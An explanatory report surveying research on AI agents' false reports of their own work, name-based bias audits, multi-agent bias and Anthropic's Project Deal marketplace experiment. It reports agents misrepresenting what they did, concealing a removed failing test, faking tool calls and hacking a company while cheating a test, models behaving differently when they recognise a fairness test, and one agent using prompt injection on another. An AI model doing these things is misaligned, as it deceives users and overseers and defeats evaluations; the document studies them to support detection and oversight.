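False reports may also be hard to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agent failures from Reddit. Misrepresentation made up 17.3 per cent of them, including 10.3 per cent in which an agent falsely described its own actions. People choose which failures to post about, so these shares do not show how often the failures happen.

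Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of such failures. Participants expected more serious types of failure to be harder to notice, and they saw false accounts of actions as both serious and hard to notice. After experiencing misrepresentation, users tended to start checking the agent's work by hand, which protects them but uses up some of the time they had hoped to save by delegating.

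### Checking claims against the trace

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to automate this checking. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the log of everything that came before it. The model splits the report into separate claims, looks for evidence about each one, and marks it as faithful or unfaithful with a reason. The four categories guide what it looks for. For instance, when a report describes tests as passing, the model checks whether they covered the version and conditions the report mentions. FaithDetector resembles the trace rubrics for the airline agent, except that it judges what the agent reported rather than how well the agent worked.

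To see whether these instructions helped, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They compared both methods with their own annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates fit these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
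| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector's headline result is a macro-F1 of 93.06 per cent, compared with 80.42 per cent for the simple question. F1 combines precision (P), the share of alarms that were correct, and recall (R), the share of unfaithful claims found, as 2PR / (P + R). FaithDetector scores 88.9 per cent on unfaithful claims and 97.2 per cent on the equivalent measure for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Because most claims are faithful and easier to classify, the macro-F1 slightly overstates how well FaithDetector catches unfaithful claims, 63 of which it missed.

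One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a button to load more. In one false alarm, it flagged an agent's report that installing software had created a file, because the agent had never confirmed the file was there. The file had not existed before, and the installation normally creates it.

Yang and colleagues wrote the categories, annotated the claims and built the detector themselves, so the annotations and the detector may share some mistakes. They tested the detector only on public projects, so its accuracy inside companies is unknown.

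Other automated checkers have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether logs supported claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of the claims, while the human reader accepted only 36 per cent. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Their experience suggests that a company should test such a checker against human judgement before relying on it.

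Checking against a trace also assumes that the trace is genuine. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A log is therefore better evidence if software outside the agent's control records it.

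### Reading internal representations

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's activations to detect false reports. Their method can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, before there is a report to check.

MCAIR takes activations from the first step of a run, from the last few steps, and from the current step. It joins them into one long list of numbers, z, and calculates a risk score:

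risk = σ(w · z + b)

The weights w and b come from training on runs that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the risk exceeds 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether any tool has failed, and whether it has used a substitute source that it must disclose. MCAIR checks the final report in a similar way.

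Xu and colleagues tested whether three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, report their own work truthfully. In some tasks they made success impossible, for example by removing a file the agent had to read. They counted a report as unfaithful if it claimed or strongly implied success anyway.

When a faithful and an unfaithful run are picked at random, MCAIR gives the unfaithful one the higher risk score about 92 per cent of the time. The best language model judge, which read the reports and logs instead, did so about 84 per cent of the time. But the judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have matched MCAIR.

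The interruptions reduced false reports considerably:

| Model | Instructions | Unfaithful without MCAIR | Unfaithful with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Pressure to finish | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report failures honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Pressure to finish | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report failures honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |

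Xu and colleagues describe the average improvement as 40.6 per cent, but it is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, from about 57 to 16 per cent. Just telling Qwen3-8B to report failures honestly achieved more than half of the improvement that MCAIR made under neutral instructions. The comparison also has no condition in which every agent checks its own work regardless of its risk score, so some of the benefit may come from the repeated checks rather than the activations.

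There is also some doubt about what the risk score detects. All the unfaithful runs came from impossible tasks, whereas many of the faithful ones came from tasks in which every tool worked. The score could therefore separate many of the runs by detecting that something had gone wrong, whether or not the agent would report it honestly. It may work less well on cases like the OverclaimBench reviews, where the agent stopped reading even though no tool had failed.

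An employer who buys a hiring agent could use a tool like FaithDetector if the vendor provides the logs. MCAIR needs access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers, so only the developer of a closed model could run MCAIR on it.

### False reports and intent

A false report is a lie only if the agent in some sense knows that it is false and wants the user to believe it. None of these studies establishes that. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by what is in the log, without reference to intent, and Xu and colleagues state that they do not treat a mismatch between report and log as evidence of deliberate deception.

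Some false reports look more like carelessness. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a single flawed proof. In the runs where it did, it restated the faulty step correctly and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described what such a proof normally contains. An agent could similarly write a work report by describing what a finished review normally involves.

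Other cases are harder to excuse. Zhang describes a session in which an agent had to convert a set of software tests. The agent noted in its written reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Moments later, it reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests, and did not mention the removal. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that the agent intended to deceive.

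Training could produce such reports without any aim to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen, but they don't test either. If human or automated graders see only a model's final report, they may grade a confident claim of success higher than an honest account of what is missing, and the model learns to make such claims. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them, so it never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it.

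OpenAI had already tried to correct this kind of behaviour after its model o3 made false claims about its own actions. The company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. They might have done worse without the training, but it evidently did not teach them to disclose unread files in a long review.

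Anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's report has to check it, whatever might make it inaccurate, but the cause matters more to developers because it affects the fix. An agent that loses track of which files it has read may only need a reliable list of them. But if training has taught an agent to hide gaps in its work, rewarding it for passing a detector could teach it to hide them better. Yang and colleagues raise this risk about using tools like their own in training.

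## Whether agents decide differently by name: hiring, lending and triage

A trace can show that a hiring agent misread a date, but not whether the agent would have scored the same application higher under another name. To find that out, researchers run the same case many times, changing only the name. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentFairBench* for decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients.

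### Profiles that differ only in a name

The method comes from labour economics. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Morla and colleagues created 48 short profiles of invented people, with no pronouns, ages or other demographic signs. They made six copies of each profile, under names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. They sent each copy to the model in a separate request, so the model could not compare them.

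| Domain | Profiles | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 24 | Advance to an interview? | 0 to 100 |
| Lending | 12 | Approve the loan? | Interest tier, 1 (best) to 5 |
| Triage | 12 | Escalate for urgent evaluation? | Acuity, 1 to 5 |

The triage part is the weakest. The prompt defines 1 as the most urgent level, while the paper's description of the benchmark gives it as 5. A clinician who reviewed the profiles also objected that triage ranks patients rather than turning them away.

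The prompts came in five versions, which were meant to represent increasing agency:

| Version | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide directly |
| Longer control | Use only the profile and apply the criteria uniformly |
| Reasoning | Reason step by step first |
| Panel | Imagine an advocate and a sceptic who reach a consensus |
| Information request | Decide now, or first ask for one more piece of information |

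Every version was a single call to the model. No tools ran, requests for information returned nothing, and the panel was one model simulating two people. AgentFairBench therefore tests the kind of judgement an agent makes at one step, and cannot show whether unfairness builds up across the steps of a run.

Morla and colleagues took four measurements:

- The flip rate is the share of profiles for which the decision changes when the name does. They mainly compare each group with the White male version.
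- The score spread is the highest of a profile's six scores minus the lowest, averaged over all profiles.
- The action rate is the share of each group that gets a positive decision.
- The request rate is how often the model asks for more information about each group. A model that demands extra evidence from some applicants treats them unequally even if it later accepts them.

### Six scores differ more than two

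Claude Haiku, which did the largest share of the work in this study, changed its score on about two thirds of repeated requests, so some of the difference in scores among the six names is noise.

In an early draft, Morla and colleagues found that the spread among six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of one unchanged profile, and they took this for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six numbers tend to be further apart than two numbers are, even if all come from the same source. For example, two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1.

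For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spreads are:

two scores: 1.128σ

six scores: 2.534σ

ratio: 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

A model that ignored names completely would produce a ratio of about 2.25. The draft's ratio of 2.4 was only 7 per cent higher, so it was almost no evidence that the model was influenced by names.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model approves each application at random 10 per cent of the time. Two decisions on the same profile will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), but six decisions will include both approvals and rejections 47 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶), which is 2.6 times as often.

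In the published version, Morla and colleagues measured the noise by repeating identical requests, then compared the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce. Of 40 comparisons, 32 exceeded the noise under the old method and only 10 under the new one.

A second test checks whether some groups consistently score higher than others. If one group always lost two points while noise moved scores by eight, the spread would hardly grow, but that group's average over many profiles would be lower than the others'. Morla and colleagues shuffled the names among each profile's six scores 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups' averages were at least as far apart as the real ones.

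### Results for four models

The results cover 7,909 decisions by Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Morla and colleagues made 34 comparisons, each for one model, domain and prompt version. They tested Haiku and Llama in every domain with every prompt version, but made only two comparisons each for Sonnet and Fable, all in hiring.

Six comparisons stood out on one test or the other. The p-value comes from the shuffling test and is adjusted for the number of comparisons. A value below 0.05 counts as significant.

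| Comparison | Spread divided by noise | p-value | Lowest group's action rate divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 | 0.94 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 | 1.000 | 0.86 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, hiring, panel | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, hiring, panel | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |

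In the first two rows, the scores varied more than expected from noise alone, but no group consistently scored higher than the others. Llama's answers to the same input barely varied, so its noise estimate was close to zero and dividing by it gave unstable results. Morla and colleagues advise cautious readers to discount both rows.

The other four rows have ordinary spreads and a consistent order, with White male names getting the lowest average score in each, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the differences between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise. Sonnet's score for an unchanged profile moved by about 2.3 points on average between runs, so rerunning an application could change its score as much as changing the name on it.

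Small differences in score can still affect decisions near a cut-off. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of the White male versions and 64.6 per cent of the Black female ones. The ratio of 0.77 is below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. But each group had about 48 decisions, so the gap is a difference of seven decisions.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the shuffling test shows that the groups differ but not which group differs from the rest. White men came last in one of two Haiku comparisons that narrowly missed significance, and Black men came last in the other, by the widest margin in the study. None of the four significant results was significant on the first 12 hiring profiles alone, although White male names also came last overall on the 12 that Morla and colleagues added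 later.

The tests showed no significant effect in lending or triage. They would probably have detected an effect of 0.8 times the noise, but would have missed one of 0.5 times the noise about half the time. The median ratio of spread to noise was 0.88, slightly below the value of about 1 expected without bias. The noise estimates may therefore be somewhat too high, which would make real differences harder to detect.

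Adding reasoning or an imagined panel did not consistently increase the differences between groups. The longer control prompt is a poor check on this, however, because it includes an instruction to apply the criteria uniformly, which might itself reduce bias. Haiku asked for more information on 8 to 17 per cent of hiring requests, depending on the group, and Llama on 42 to 50 per cent. Neither model did so consistently more or less often for any group.

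Names also signal class. In 56 per cent of their ratings, ten volunteers who saw only the names assumed that the Black names belonged to people of lower social status, but they never assumed this of the White names. In 95 per cent of cases, they assumed that the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. If an agent decides differently for Greg Walsh and Jamal Washington, the difference could therefore reflect race, class or how familiar each name is, and substituting names cannot separate these.

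### Other audits of hiring decisions

A much larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), supports the surprising direction of the AgentFairBench result. It tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically White or Black. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White candidates for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. The largest gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, which also scored White men lowest in AgentFairBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black candidates by 0.70 points, far too little for AgentFairBench to detect. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train their models, but they tested only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5.

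Newer models may show even less difference by name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused 36 of the AgentFairBench profiles with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. When the models ranked four applications of different quality, the one listed first gained 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the data could not establish that position mattered more.

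Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what each request was for. When a request contained four identical applications under different names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, and they gave all four applications the same rank. They never described a request with a single profile that way. A model that recognises a fairness test may behave better than usual, so this finding supports AgentFairBench's approach of showing one profile at a time.

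The direction can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The versions also differed in how they described the candidate, with words such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same description and had four of the models act as an ordinary recruiter, three still gave higher estimates to the version with a man's name, title and pronouns. An employer who checked only whom a model invites to interview would miss this kind of difference.

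### An agent that does use tools

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) examined what AgentFairBench leaves out. They studied an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays by calling other programs, such as one that classifies diseases and one that marks out parts of the image. They ran the agent on five language models and used the traces to compare how it handled different patients.

The agent used its tools in somewhat different sequences for men and women. On one of the two datasets, it more often went back to the classifier for male patients after using a program that displays the image. The men and women had different X-rays, so some of the differences may have had good medical reasons. A test with matched profiles would have ruled those out.

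Xu, Jin and Li's accuracy figures have a weakness similar to the one in Morla and colleagues' early draft. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on 2,500 questions differed by 3.2 points between men and women. But Xu, Jin and Li report only the size of the gap, not which sex did better, and chance alone makes that size greater than zero. If half the questions concerned women, an agent that served both sexes equally well would still show an average gap of about 1.5 points. The lower end of their interval for Qwen3-VL is 0.2 points, so the agent may have been much fairer than the 3.2-point gap suggests.

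### Groups of models

Developers sometimes have several models discuss a decision, partly in the hope that they will correct one another. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes decisions fairer. Groups of three models used census records to predict whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Bias here is the difference in accuracy between men and women, so a bias of 0.115 means the predictions were right 11.5 percentage points more often for one sex.

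In one form of discussion, the models saw each other's answers from the start. In the other, each model wrote a draft before reading the others'.

| Members | Bias of each alone | Group, open discussion | Group, drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
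| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from the bias of its members and that developers must test the group as a whole. The recommendation is sensible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The table gives no margins of error, and changing five of the 488 predictions would be enough to raise the first group's bias from 0.115 to 0.133.

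Across all their simulations of this task, the median group was about 3 per cent less biased than a member working alone. In the worst 5 per cent of comparisons, bias rose by at least 38 per cent. Madigan and colleagues also report some tenfold increases on other measures. These are hard to interpret, because a few changed answers can multiply a tiny initial bias.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a mathematics course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, so they knew where the bias started. The bias score adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowered the rate from 40 to 25 per cent for women and raised it from 35 to 40 per cent for men, the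 score would be 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

In the fullest version, one agent described patterns in the data, then a second agent and an ordinary statistical program each made predictions. When the two agreed, the system used the program's answer. When they disagreed, a third agent acted as judge. If only the predicting agent was biased, the average effect of that bias across five models was 74 per cent smaller than in a version without the program and the judge.

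The protection weakened when all three agents had the instruction, since the judge was then biased too. Wu and colleagues report that the combined bias exceeded the sum of the biases that the agents caused separately. Their own figures for mathematics support this for only two of the five models:

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
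| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the margin of error. An independent check therefore seems to suppress a bias that only one agent has, but not one that the agents share. A shared bias is more likely if a developer builds every agent on the same model.

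Discussion may also make a weak preference stronger. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), four agents in a row chose among three people, for example to decide who should get priority for treatment, and each agent read the reasoning of those before it. The choices became more one-sided along the chain. But Li and colleagues count any departure from equal odds as bias, so agents that grew more confident for a good reason would also score as more biased. Yang-Smith and colleagues found similar measurement problems across the research they reviewed. Few of the measures were designed for groups of agents, and the measures vary so much that the results are hard to compare.

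### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

Even with perfect measurements, an agent could be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for accounting jobs, and 50 from group A and 20 from group B are qualified. The hiring agent has the same error rates in both groups, inviting 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the unqualified ones.

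| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants invited | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All applicants invited | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Qualified share of those invited | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The agent satisfies equal error rates, since a qualified person has the same chance of being invited in either group. It fails statistical parity, because it invites 50 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of the other. It also fails equal precision, which requires the same share of invited candidates to be qualified in each group. An interviewer who noticed that half of the invited candidates from group B were unqualified might start to distrust every invited candidate from that group.

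No adjustment can satisfy all three criteria. Let p be the qualified share of a group, t the chance that the agent invites a qualified applicant, and f the chance that it invites an unqualified one. If t and f are the same for both groups, then:

share invited = f + p(t − f)

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p differs between the groups, the shares invited are equal only if t = f, which means that the agent chooses no better than chance. Precision is equal only if f = 0, which means that the agent never invites anyone unqualified. Both conditions hold only if it invites nobody. Computer scientists call such findings impossibility results, and Morla and colleagues acknowledge that these also apply to their approach.

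Fairness criteria can also conflict in practice. In Madigan and colleagues' simulations, the typical group of models reduced the gap in error rates between men and women but increased the gap in precision.

Name-substitution audits avoid the conflict because they give every group identical profiles, and so equal shares of qualified people. Among real applicants, that share can differ between groups. An agent that ignored names completely would pass AgentFairBench but could still invite 50 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of another. Whether that is unjust depends partly on why fewer people in the second group count as qualified. The cause may be the employer's own rule, such as a cut-off for employment gaps that disqualifies mothers more often than other applicants.

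A requirement that an agent be "fair" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a fairness criterion and defends the choice to the people who do worse under it. An employer might accept unequal invitation rates so that qualified applicants from each group have equal chances, or might lower the bar for one group to equalize the rates. These audits also cover only the people an agent decides about, so they would not show whether it serves some of its users worse than others.

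## Unequal agents in one marketplace: Anthropic's Project Deal

Anthropic has tested what happens when some users have better agents than others, a case of what Sharp and colleagues call agentic inequality. In December 2025, it let 69 of its employees buy and sell their belongings through agents, and in part of the experiment it secretly gave some of them a weaker agent. *Project Deal* (April 2026) compares how well these people did with how well they thought they had done.

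### How the market worked

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. It also gave everyone a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned and spent.

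The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. A program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never consulted the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Each participant brought the same goods and wishes to every run, so a consistent difference between Opus and Haiku users in Runs B and C should come from the model.

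Only Run A was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to hand over the goods. Participants learned which run was real only after answering a survey about all four. Run A used only Opus, so no deal made by a Haiku agent took effect, and nobody lost money by having the weaker model.

### What the stronger model gained

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
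|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each price difference was about an eighth of the mean. The four runs produced 782 deals, or between five and six per person in each run. Someone with Haiku who bought and sold about equally often would therefore have been roughly $10 to $15 worse off on price over the whole market.

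Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, the average price gap was $3.64. Some items showed much larger gaps. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

The ruby example also suggests how the gap arose. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. The $20 gap between the asking prices was two thirds of the final difference. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a controlled bargaining test at Salesforce. The agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

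Some of the price advantage may not come from bargaining. The agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, probably in part because the two groups of buyers bought different things.

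Any extra money a seller gets comes from the buyer, so this part of the advantage moves money between users and would disappear if everyone had the same model. Weak agents can also waste value that the two sides could have shared. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, compares agents with a theoretical rational negotiator. It concludes that a model's capability determines how much of the possible gain its agents realise and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

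Participants in Project Deal apparently couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. At least one agent did follow its style instructions, staying in character throughout as the exasperated cowboy its owner had requested. Participants chose their own style, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

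### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Suppose that 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer. A person with a weak agent might rate an overpriced purchase 5 and an underpriced sale 3, which would still average 4. Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to +0.7, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

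The survey also asked people to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference on average, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

2 × [C(28, 17) + C(28, 18) + ... + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.345

or about one in three, which matches Anthropic's own figure. C(28, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 28.

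So the rankings don't show whether people preferred the stronger model or were indifferent. For a significant result, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus run. Even if 70 per cent of all such users preferred it, a sample of 28 would reach that number only about half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* says that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out", but this survey can't establish that.

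The 11 people who preferred their Haiku run may have had good reason. Prices and deal counts measure how well an agent bargains, but only part of how well it serves a person. Someone who overpaid by $3 for a book they had wanted for years could reasonably prefer that outcome to a cheaper book they would never read. More deals are not always better either. In the real run, one of the completed deals was an Opus agent's purchase of a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had.

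### Why a loss is hard to see

A price of $38 for a broken ten-year-old bicycle looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the same buyer's agent would have paid $65. In an ordinary market, nobody learns what a different agent would have got.

Experience wouldn't do much to help people notice the price differences. Anthropic could only just detect them in 782 deals, even after matching identical items across runs. Someone with six deals, for different items priced from a few dollars to perhaps a hundred, has almost no chance of noticing an average loss of $2.50.

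The survey showed participants the results of all four runs, a comparison that customers don't normally have. But participants didn't know that the runs used different models. They saw four collections of goods and money, so they had no particular reason to blame a worse price on the agent rather than on luck.

### Which disclosures would reveal it

Much of the information that makes an agent transparent would leave this kind of loss hidden. The bicycle's owner could have learned the following from different disclosures:

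| Disclosure | What it would show the owner | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The bicycle sold for $38 | Whether more was possible |
| The full trace | The asking price and every counteroffer | What another agent would have done |
| The models on both sides | Other sellers had a stronger agent | How much difference that makes |
| Average results for each model | Sellers with Haiku get about $2.68 less for the same item | Whether this sale was affected |
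| Replays with a stronger model | Opus sold the same bicycle for $65 | How much was luck, unless there are many replays |

An agent could report its work honestly and explain every step truthfully, yet still leave its user worse off than other users. Detecting this requires data about other people's deals, which only the operator of the market is likely to have. Raza and colleagues propose population-level reports for people whom an agent affects, and such reports would also suit users of weaker agents.

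Replays raise a privacy problem, since they would have to reuse the other party's instructions, including the most that person was willing to pay. Naming the model on each side could also backfire, because a seller's agent might hold out for more if the buyer's agent is shown to run on a weak model. Project Deal didn't test any of these disclosures.

People accept that some can afford better lawyers than others, but someone who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from October that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the company has also considered having users sign a document confirming an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would show the other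 side that the agent has authority to bargain, but not how well it bargains.

A market's operator could instead make bargaining skill matter less. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. In one common type, each buyer's agent submits a single sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the user, so a stronger model can't gain an advantage by haggling, though the agent would still have to know that value.

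### How far the result carries

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers who worked for the company that made both models, and they were trading with colleagues. One participant asked for an agent that would come across as nice, not as a haggler. The stakes were low, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Eight of the 69 participants never started the survey, and nine more didn't finish it. If unhappy people were more likely to drop out, the ratings are too favourable.

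Less friendly markets could be harder on weak agents. 凤凰网 describes more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. In one, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information. But bargaining skill matters only where prices are negotiable, so Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, doubts that online sellers would earn much more by using better agents.

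Anthropic's *Project Swap* repeated the comparison under tighter control in September 2026. Employees in six offices traded books through agents, and Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions, though 凤凰网 reports a slight advantage for agents told to be ruthless. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This is fairer to the group, but users might reasonably object that they weren't asked. The larger problem was how little information agents had about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

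A simulated market avoids this uncertainty about what people want. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University invented both the customers and the businesses, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The benefit of a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes usually cost $20, a correct order at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer, while an order at $15 from a restaurant without outdoor seating is worth −$15. Adding up U over all customers gives a total that the researchers can compare with the best possible result.

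When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that best result. With an ordinary search, longer lists of results made the outcome worse. Increasing the list from three results to 100 in the large restaurant market reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These are older models, and Bansal and colleagues compared whole markets run on different models rather than making strong and weak agents bargain with each other. Their simulation can measure a customer's loss exactly, but it has no human customers, so it can't test whether people would notice a loss.

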